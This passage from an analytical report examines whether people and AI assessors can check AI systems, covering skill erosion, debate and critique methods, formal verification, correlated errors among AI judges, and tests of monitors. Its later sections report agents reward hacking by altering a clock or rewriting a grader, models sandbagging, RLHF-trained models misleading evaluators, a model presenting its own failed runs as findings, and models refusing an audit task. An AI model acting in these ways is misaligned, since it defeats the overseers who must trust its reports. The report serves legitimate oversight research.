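The first result is probably too large. Participants had to solve a few early problems to stay in the analysis, and people who could not do fractions could pass with the AI's help. In the improved version, everyone took a test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

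These effects followed only 10 to 15 minutes of help, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the effects last even an hour. Pay did not depend on correct answers. In two of the three experiments, people who had used AI were significantly more likely to skip a problem, so some of the gap may come from giving up. That would still matter in an auditor, because much of the job is to keep checking after a first look finds nothing.

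Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial, with patent lawyers doing their own kind of work. They gave some of the lawyers AI for three months, then set a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better than the control group on average, but their scores were more often either poor or good. According to the review of earlier work in Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

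Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces improved a little more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in the traces went with a gain smaller by about 6% of the average. There was no significant slowdown among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao's interpretation is that AI users reach such contests only if they use AI to help them practise, not to replace practice. This is plausible, but programmers who get better without AI also solve more problems at the first attempt.

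### Errors that need no loss of skill

Automation bias can affect people whose skill is intact. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley classed over-reliance as "misuse" that leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They listed workload and the machine's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

Jussupow and colleagues (2021), whose work Yao also reviews, found that incorrect AI advice led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice, among experienced radiologists as well as novices. They could have done better by ignoring the AI, so the errors came from how they used their knowledge. In another study in Yao's review, recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. If that is typical, a better AI assessor could get less scrutiny than a mediocre one.

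The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, applies this to government, where several US states are writing laws that require a person to review an AI system's recommendations. In his research, people whose AI assistant gave direct answers relied on it more over time, and were less able to spot even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. People may therefore scrutinize an AI assessor's verdicts no more closely when it attaches forty pages of reasoning to each than when it attaches none.

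### The competence shadow

Automation bias usually means accepting something wrong, but *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) focuses more on what people fail to think of. Safety engineers list the ways a product might hurt someone, and some now ask an AI system for a first draft. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, which is Siddique's example, an AI draft might cover collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how a person with dementia could react to the robot. Every line of the draft may be correct, and the engineer who reviews it may still never consider the missing hazard. The index of newborn health in the Makena file was also misleading because of what it left out.

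Siddique describes four ways in which a draft narrows the reviewer's search, and gives each an illustrative value:

- The draft sets the categories, so the reviewer considers only 80% of the possible failures.
- Checking what is in the draft takes up 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for finding what is missing.
- The reviewer doubts hazards that the AI did not mention, and keeps only 70% of them.
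- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for analysis to 60% of what it was.

He multiplies these together (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) and gets about 0.10. If these numbers are right, the reviewer has about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed.

Suppose a product has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and the AI would find 65. In what Siddique calls serial working, the AI goes first and the engineer reviews its draft. An engineer who hadn't read the draft would find 85% of the 35 hazards the AI missed, or about 30, for a total of 95. The engineer who has read it finds only a tenth as many, or 3. The total is then 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

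For a single reviewer, the general formula is:

Quality of serial working = A + (1 − A) × s × H

A is the share of hazards the AI finds, H is the share the engineer would find alone, and s is the product of the four effects. With these values of s and H, the paper's formula implies that serial working matches the unaided engineer only if the AI finds about 84% of the hazards, although the paper prints this threshold as 74%.

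In independent working, the engineers and the AI make separate lists, and a lead analyst merges them. Nobody has seen the draft, so the first three effects disappear. The remaining danger is that everyone has the same blind spots:

Quality of independent working = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A)

Here k is the number of engineers, r is how strongly their blind spots correlate with the AI's, and b is the probability of a shared blind spot. Siddique sets r at 0.3 and b at 0.4. With those values, three engineers and the AI together find 88 of the 100 hazards.

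That comparison is unfair to serial working because it sets three engineers against one. With a single engineer, the second formula gives 84, which is still far better than 68 but slightly worse than the 85 the engineer would find alone. Adding the AI's list cannot remove anything from the engineer's, so the formula needs repair. If the engineer and the AI had no blind spots in common, the merged list would contain 95.

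Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in real safety work, so the totals are not predictions. His assumption that a reviewer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much also looks harsh, because people probably find the easiest omissions early. The result also depends on the AI being worse than the engineer. If the AI found 95 of the 100 hazards, serial working would produce at least 95 even if the reviewer found nothing more, though nobody would be looking effectively for the other five.

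The model is still useful because it identifies the order of work as something to test. Siddique's best result, 90 hazards, comes from having the engineer make a full list before the AI looks for gaps in it. An experiment could compare this approach with serial working quite cheaply by giving both groups a design with known faults.

### Where AI has made people better

Some people have become more skilled since machines overtook them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after programs such as AlphaGo surpassed human champions. As their decisions improved, they also played more moves that nobody had played before.

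Some of this gain could be memory, because a player who learns the openings a program rates highly will score well when a program does the marking. But chess players show a similar gain in their ratings, which depend on beating other people. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), another study that Yao reviews, found that training with chess computers raised ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

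AI can also teach pupils if it does not do their work for them. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school pupils an ordinary ChatGPT interface for mathematics practice. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but their grades in a later exam without AI fell by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades. Workers, too, can retain some of what they learn from AI when it is unavailable. During outages of an AI assistant at a call centre, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

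These cases make it harder to argue that skill must decline as machines improve. But Go and chess players both have to compete without the programs they train with, so they must still think for themselves, and both find out quickly whether a move was good. Narayanan expects people to spend much of their working time controlling AI, which could keep them in practice if the job resembles a Go player's training. It probably would not if the job consisted of approving reports on hidden faults, where a wrong approval may go unnoticed for years.

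### The people who evaluate AI

None of these studies tested regulators, auditors or researchers who assess AI systems. The closest evidence comes from the debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence about AI's effects on skill is scarce in every profession. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale on which people now use AI, and companies' large-scale usage data do not show whether anyone has learned anything. The paper acknowledges that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

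The evidence from other fields also applies unevenly to AI evaluation. The occupation is young, so few evaluators have the decades of practice that the Polish doctors had, and many future evaluators will have used AI assistants since they were students. The trials with newcomers are therefore a better guide than the colonoscopy studies. They give more reason for concern, though mainly about people who let the AI do the whole task.

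An agency could find out more about whether its evaluators are losing skill by having them look for planted faults in records without AI, then repeating the exercise each year with new faults. Even if their scores held steady, the evaluators would face increasingly capable AI systems, whereas doctors looking for adenomas will find that they look much the same in ten years.

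## Whether people can check systems more capable than themselves

Checking an answer often takes much less ability than producing it. Where that is true, people could evaluate systems more capable than themselves. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Optimists hope that people can supervise very capable AI systems in the same way, and that AI can help by showing them where to look.

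Many answers have no simple check, including whether a developer's model is harmless. Research on scalable oversight seeks methods that let weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves, by breaking a judgement too hard for anyone to make into smaller ones that people can make.

### How the methods are meant to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-known method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A person or a weaker AI system picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Debate relies on lies being easier to expose than to defend, since an opponent has to find only one weak point.

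Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, which the judge has no time to add up. The honest system asks its opponent for the subtotal of each half. If those subtotals add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, and the honest system picks that half. They then divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry, so the judge can settle the dispute by looking up that entry, without having to trust either system.

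Most questions do not divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can also build a long argument around a mistake that its honest opponent cannot find, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and have designed forms of debate that aim to reduce it.

In a critique, one AI system lists the faults it finds in another's answer, and the judge checks each alleged fault instead of searching the whole answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

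In weak supervision, researchers train a capable model on labels from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. They hope that the capable model already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels only have to show how to use it. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. But the researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers. A model might instead learn to predict its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and a supervisor without the correct answers would not notice.

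### Debate in practice

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found gains when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than helping judges check arguments. Regulators often have the information they need but struggle to understand it, so the weaker results from fully informed judges are more relevant to them.

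Carro and colleagues ran experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

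| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after questioning one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy, but help from a single adviser did not. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. Those who read a debate began below 50% and finished a little above it. They also began 10 points behind the people with a single adviser and finished 9 points ahead, so the size of their gain somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. When judges answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate, the improvement was not statistically significant.

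The single-adviser result is discouraging because that setup is the closest to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer usually hears from only one model. In earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a critic helps, using only AI judges and programming and logic problems with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument brought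 no measurable improvement.

In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked far less once a critic had joined in, and tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations. But the second resembles automation bias in people, so any agency that gives its staff an AI critic should test whether they verify what the critic reports or merely repeat it.

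### How much the gap in ability matters

A judge who can evaluate today's models might not be able to evaluate much stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. AI models played both roles in four games: a game in which the opponent hid a flaw in a program; Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer; debate; and a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from its developer.

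They gave each model separate ratings as overseer and opponent, on the scale that chess players use:

Probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Here G is the overseer's rating at the game and H is the opponent's. The overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if the opponent is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time,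 while a chain of two 200-point steps succeeds only 6% of the time (24% for each step). If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time, and a chain of four succeeds 52% of the time. On these numbers, a chain helps when the game already favours the overseer, but adding steps soon stops helping.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability on a public chatbot ranking, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for flaws hidden in code and 9.4% in the escape game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Even the debate result is modest, since a judge who decided a single debate by tossing a coin would be right half the time.

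These results do not estimate how well a human regulator would do, because no people took part and the hidden flaws were often obvious to a human reader. The differences between the games are more informative. In debate, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained almost nothing, so greater capability favoured oversight. In the code game, greater capability helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because weaker attackers often failed to produce a working flaw. When an attack did work, those of the stronger models were no harder to spot. Rost left open how large a gap in ability must be before oversight breaks down, and these results suggest the answer depends on the task.

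### Convincing without being right

Training can also make an AI system better at winning approval without making it better at the work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model with a standard method that rewards answers human evaluators like. People then had a few minutes to judge each of its answers to questions about a text and each of its solutions to programming problems. They found the model more convincing after the training, but its answers were correct no more often, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers had not asked the model to deceive anyone. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, but people overseeing AI are normally short of time.

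Debate has not eliminated judge hacking, the term researchers now use for exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments from 2026. In one, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. The other gave the first evidence that training through debate leads to less reward hacking than having an AI system grade answers directly. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Carro and colleagues did not train their own debaters to win, so their human judges never faced debaters that had been trained against human judges.

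Even a judge who assesses every test answer correctly can be misled about how a system behaves elsewhere, because AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Debate and critiques help people judge the answers they see, but they cannot help with behaviour that a system shows only outside tests.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification avoids both problems by using a small trusted program to check a proof that a statement or piece of software meets an exact specification. The proof covers every input in the specification, so it holds even if the software can detect tests, and its validity doesn't depend on how persuasive its author is. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI is well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

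The best demonstration comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude's has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take about 150 days.

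People can sometimes check a result without being able to follow how it was reached. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the formal language Lean is far too long for any person to hold in mind, but readers have excellent grounds for accepting it if they trust Lean's proof checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. The theorem fits on one line and says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

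Proofs can also cover software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz testing, in which a small program feeds a library huge numbers of arbitrary inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A clean fuzzing result covers only the inputs tried, whereas the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

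Anthropic's project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 test entry points and applies to a mathematical model of a machine with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The guarantee rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library could satisfy it and still return wrong answers.

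### What a person must still judge

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post for a company that sells verification, that a proof checker cannot establish whether the mathematical model matches the real software or whether the specification describes what people want.

In a 2026 paper, Cornish and colleagues asked an AI system to translate a false claim into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and the proof checker would have accepted a proof of it. Cornish and colleagues saw this kind of silent change in all the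 specialised translation models they tested, and it was worst in the models that translated correct statements best.

Smaller errors in a specification can matter too. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, includes a case in which a model wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", so the specification excluded valid inputs. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) warns of specifications that contain a condition defined to be always true, which any program would meet.

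The mathematical model can also fail to match the software. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a widely used database coordinates its copies, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method. The description passed every check but barely resembled the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus report that, across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct form and about 46% for agreement with the code.

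Errors outside the proof have affected real products. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a harsh critic, a bug in a lower layer of a formally verified cryptographic library's code made it give wrong outputs. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a post for a verification company, that developers should state exactly what they have proved, against which specification and under what assumptions. Cody Gunton examined another company's announcement that it had verified the core of a product, and described the work's known limits and the gaps found later. The programmer Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but says the label alone gives him little confidence because people use it to mean so many things.

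People can find faults like these because a specification is usually much shorter than its proof, but reading one takes skill. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the definitions and theorem statements as harder to write than the proofs. The company's engineers spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them. Having another AI system check specifications would be risky, since AI judges in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

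A specification works much like the surrogate endpoint in the Makena trial. Someone must decide whether "does not crash on inputs under 64 MB" is a good enough stand-in for "secure".

### Why "this system is safe" resists proof

Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people must state a property before they can verify it. TLA+, a language for describing the design of complex systems, can easily express claims about a system's own states, such as that at most one traffic light is ever green or that a light will eventually turn yellow, but safety mostly concerns what happens to people.

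To prove that a chatbot will never help anyone make a poison, somebody would need an exact test of whether a piece of text helps. A sentence that is useless to a child might be all a chemist needs, and a patient user could collect the instructions through twenty innocent-looking requests. A developer could perhaps prove that the chatbot never produces any of 10,000 forbidden sentences, but it could still give the same information in other words.

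A "safe" system must also avoid every other serious harm, including harms nobody has listed. A proof of safety would need a model of the world in which the system operates, including its users, its attackers and the other software it can reach, and that world keeps changing after the proof is finished. Deciding which harms to list also requires noticing what is missing, which no proof checker can do.

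Engineers can prove narrower properties of the ordinary software around an AI system. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Engineers might similarly prove that a model's messages can leave a computer only through a program that records them. This would make the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor favour more dependable, but people would still have to read the records.

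### Experts grading by hand

Most work, including most safety assessment, has no exact specification, so people have to read it to judge it. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The graders could therefore see a large difference that did not show up in the benchmarks. They found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

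*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical fault from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who knew how such experiments work could recognise the mistake even if they could not outperform GPT-6 Astra on a mathematics test.

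Graders of freelance work have had similar success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that people who compared AI work with a professional's judged the work of the best model, Claude Fable 5, at least as good on only 15.8% of projects. But graders sometimes need more than the finished product. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 faked one image of a three-dimensional design, and that catching this required opening the design file and inspecting its geometry.

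This is good evidence that experts can still find serious faults in the work of leading models. It doesn't show how many they miss, because an unnoticed fault would have left the score too high. Only planting faults in the work, or discovering missed ones later, could show that. Epoch's staff were also judging the kind of work they do themselves, and had no reason to suspect that a model was hiding something from them. They may also get less practice as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

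### Which claims people can check

How capable a system is matters less, on this evidence, than whether a claim about it leaves something that a person can inspect.

| Claim | What a person needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A certain request makes the system produce something harmful | The request, and enough knowledge to recognise the harm |
| The system's analysis of some data is sound | Expertise, time and access to the underlying work. An AI critic can help if the person verifies its points |
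| A piece of ordinary software never does some exactly defined thing | A proof checker, and somebody able to judge the specification and its assumptions |
| The system lacks a dangerous ability | Tests that bring out its full ability, which evaluators cannot be sure they have |
| The system has no harmful aim that would appear only outside tests | Nothing that debate, critiques or proof can currently provide |

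People can check the claim in the top row unaided. They can often check the next two with help, and AI may well make them better at judging those claims. The bottom two claims are different because they are about what is absent from a system that could behave differently when watched. More capable critics might find more of the faults that exist, but when a critic finds none, the judge still has to decide how strong that is as evidence that there are none.

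A regulator can sometimes replace a claim from the bottom of the table with one from higher up. For example, inspectors can establish that a particular computer has no internet connection, even though they cannot establish that a model would never misuse one. But without the connection, the model can't do the tasks that require it. Companies want their AI agents to send messages, spend money and write software, so many will ask for permission to deploy systems whose safety depends on their own behavior.

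## Whether AI assessors fail independently of the AI they assess

If a system's safety depends on its own behaviour, somebody has to keep monitoring what it does, and there will usually be too many records for people to read. An agency could have one AI assessor read the records and a second check them again. Goldman's calculation showed that a second opinion adds nothing if it copies the first. Two real assessors will probably be only partly independent, and the protection they offer depends on how independent they are.

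### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two assessors each miss 10% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the second misses a tenth of the faults the first missed, so 1% of faults get through.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two assessors tend to make on the same cases. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each assessor misses a share p of the faults:

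Share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.6, both assessors miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%, of faults. The second assessor misses 64% of the faults that the first one missed, even though it misses only 10% of faults overall. Adding it therefore cuts misses by just over a third, while an agency that assumed independence would expect a cut of nine-tenths.

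The same reasoning applies to an assessor and the system it assesses. If an AI system writes a flawed analysis because of a gap in its knowledge, an assessor with the same gap will probably miss the flaw too.

### The same wrong answers

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, tested on 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when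 they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An assessor that underrates stronger models could underestimate a dangerous ability.

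Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

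Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models in the study, marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

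Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as capability rose across 130 models, though they did not establish why. If the trend continues, AI assessors will increasingly miss the same errors while people come to depend on them more.

### Whether a different developer helps

Choosing an assessor from another company seems to make its errors only slightly more independent of those of the AI it assesses. Kim and colleagues studied two multiple-choice datasets and found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points in one and about 2 in the other. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated job applicants' résumés, sharing a developer had no clear effect.

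Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

Effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

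The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

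Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known labels.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
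| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Across the six leading models, pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. On a second set of 300 cases about safety, the correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok was 0.60.

Wrong labels may explain part of this. Suppose two judges err independently and are each right 96% of the time, but 4% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the bad labels, so each will appear about 92% accurate, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random made little difference for a set of weaker judges, but bad labels matter much more when judges rarely err. Kohli's results suggest that labels are not the whole explanation. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine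 judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Mixing strong and weak judges reduced shared errors more than mixing judges from different companies. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. If a strong assessor that misses 10% of faults is paired with a weak one that misses 35%, at that correlation 4.5% of faults get past both. For two strong assessors with a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 6.4%, although the weak assessor would probably raise more false alarms. Greater independence does not guarantee a more accurate majority vote. In the 400 cases, the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven judges.

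### Judges that favour their own work

An assessor may also favour its own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked answers to medical questions, and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, as would be expected if judges prefer the content or style they would produce themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the judges it tested, which were models that handle images as well as text, preferred their own output. In Epoch AI's trials, models preferred their own output to better human work.

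Other tests found little or no bias of this kind. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no family preference after controlling for answer quality. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern when leading models graded one another's responses on child safety.

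Self-preference therefore varies with the task and the model, so an agency would have to measure it for the assessor it planned to use. Keeping a model from grading itself would not remove the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found.

### Catching agents that misbehave

Most of this research uses exam questions or pairs of answers, which are much simpler than the record of an agent that may have been cheating. METR (2025) introduced MALT, a set of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing AI monitors, and made 7,179 of them public. People reviewed 2,690 transcripts in the full set, labelling 1,676 as showing unwanted or suspicious behaviour and 1,014 as harmless. The set includes 103 cases of an agent reward hacking without being told to.

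The set also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR found no severe natural examples, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another Claude model edit the instructions out of Sonnet's written reasoning.

METR set the monitors to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, about as many as its staff could check during an evaluation. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. They missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scoring software would record a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero, with a statement that the agent had not tampered with timers.

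In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the political scientists Andy Hall and Dan Thompson (2026) repeated the exercise with three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two of the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. With false alarms again at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every model caught an agent that had rewritten its grader to pass everything. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking but missed some subtler cases, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*.

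Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the job. Hall and Thompson suspected that different wording would have gotten them to comply, but kept METR's prompt so the results would be comparable. If an agency relied on one company's newest models, all of them could refuse the same audit.

The pilot measured how much the auditors missed. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether an auditor is more lenient towards models from its own company. The sandbagging result probably also overstates the auditors' ability, because the agents often stated their plans in their reasoning. When METR hid that reasoning, its monitors caught less sandbagging.

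*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test, run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tested the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably identify which ones had been trained to underperform. The investigators were people with good tools, and nothing suggests that people without AI would have done better.

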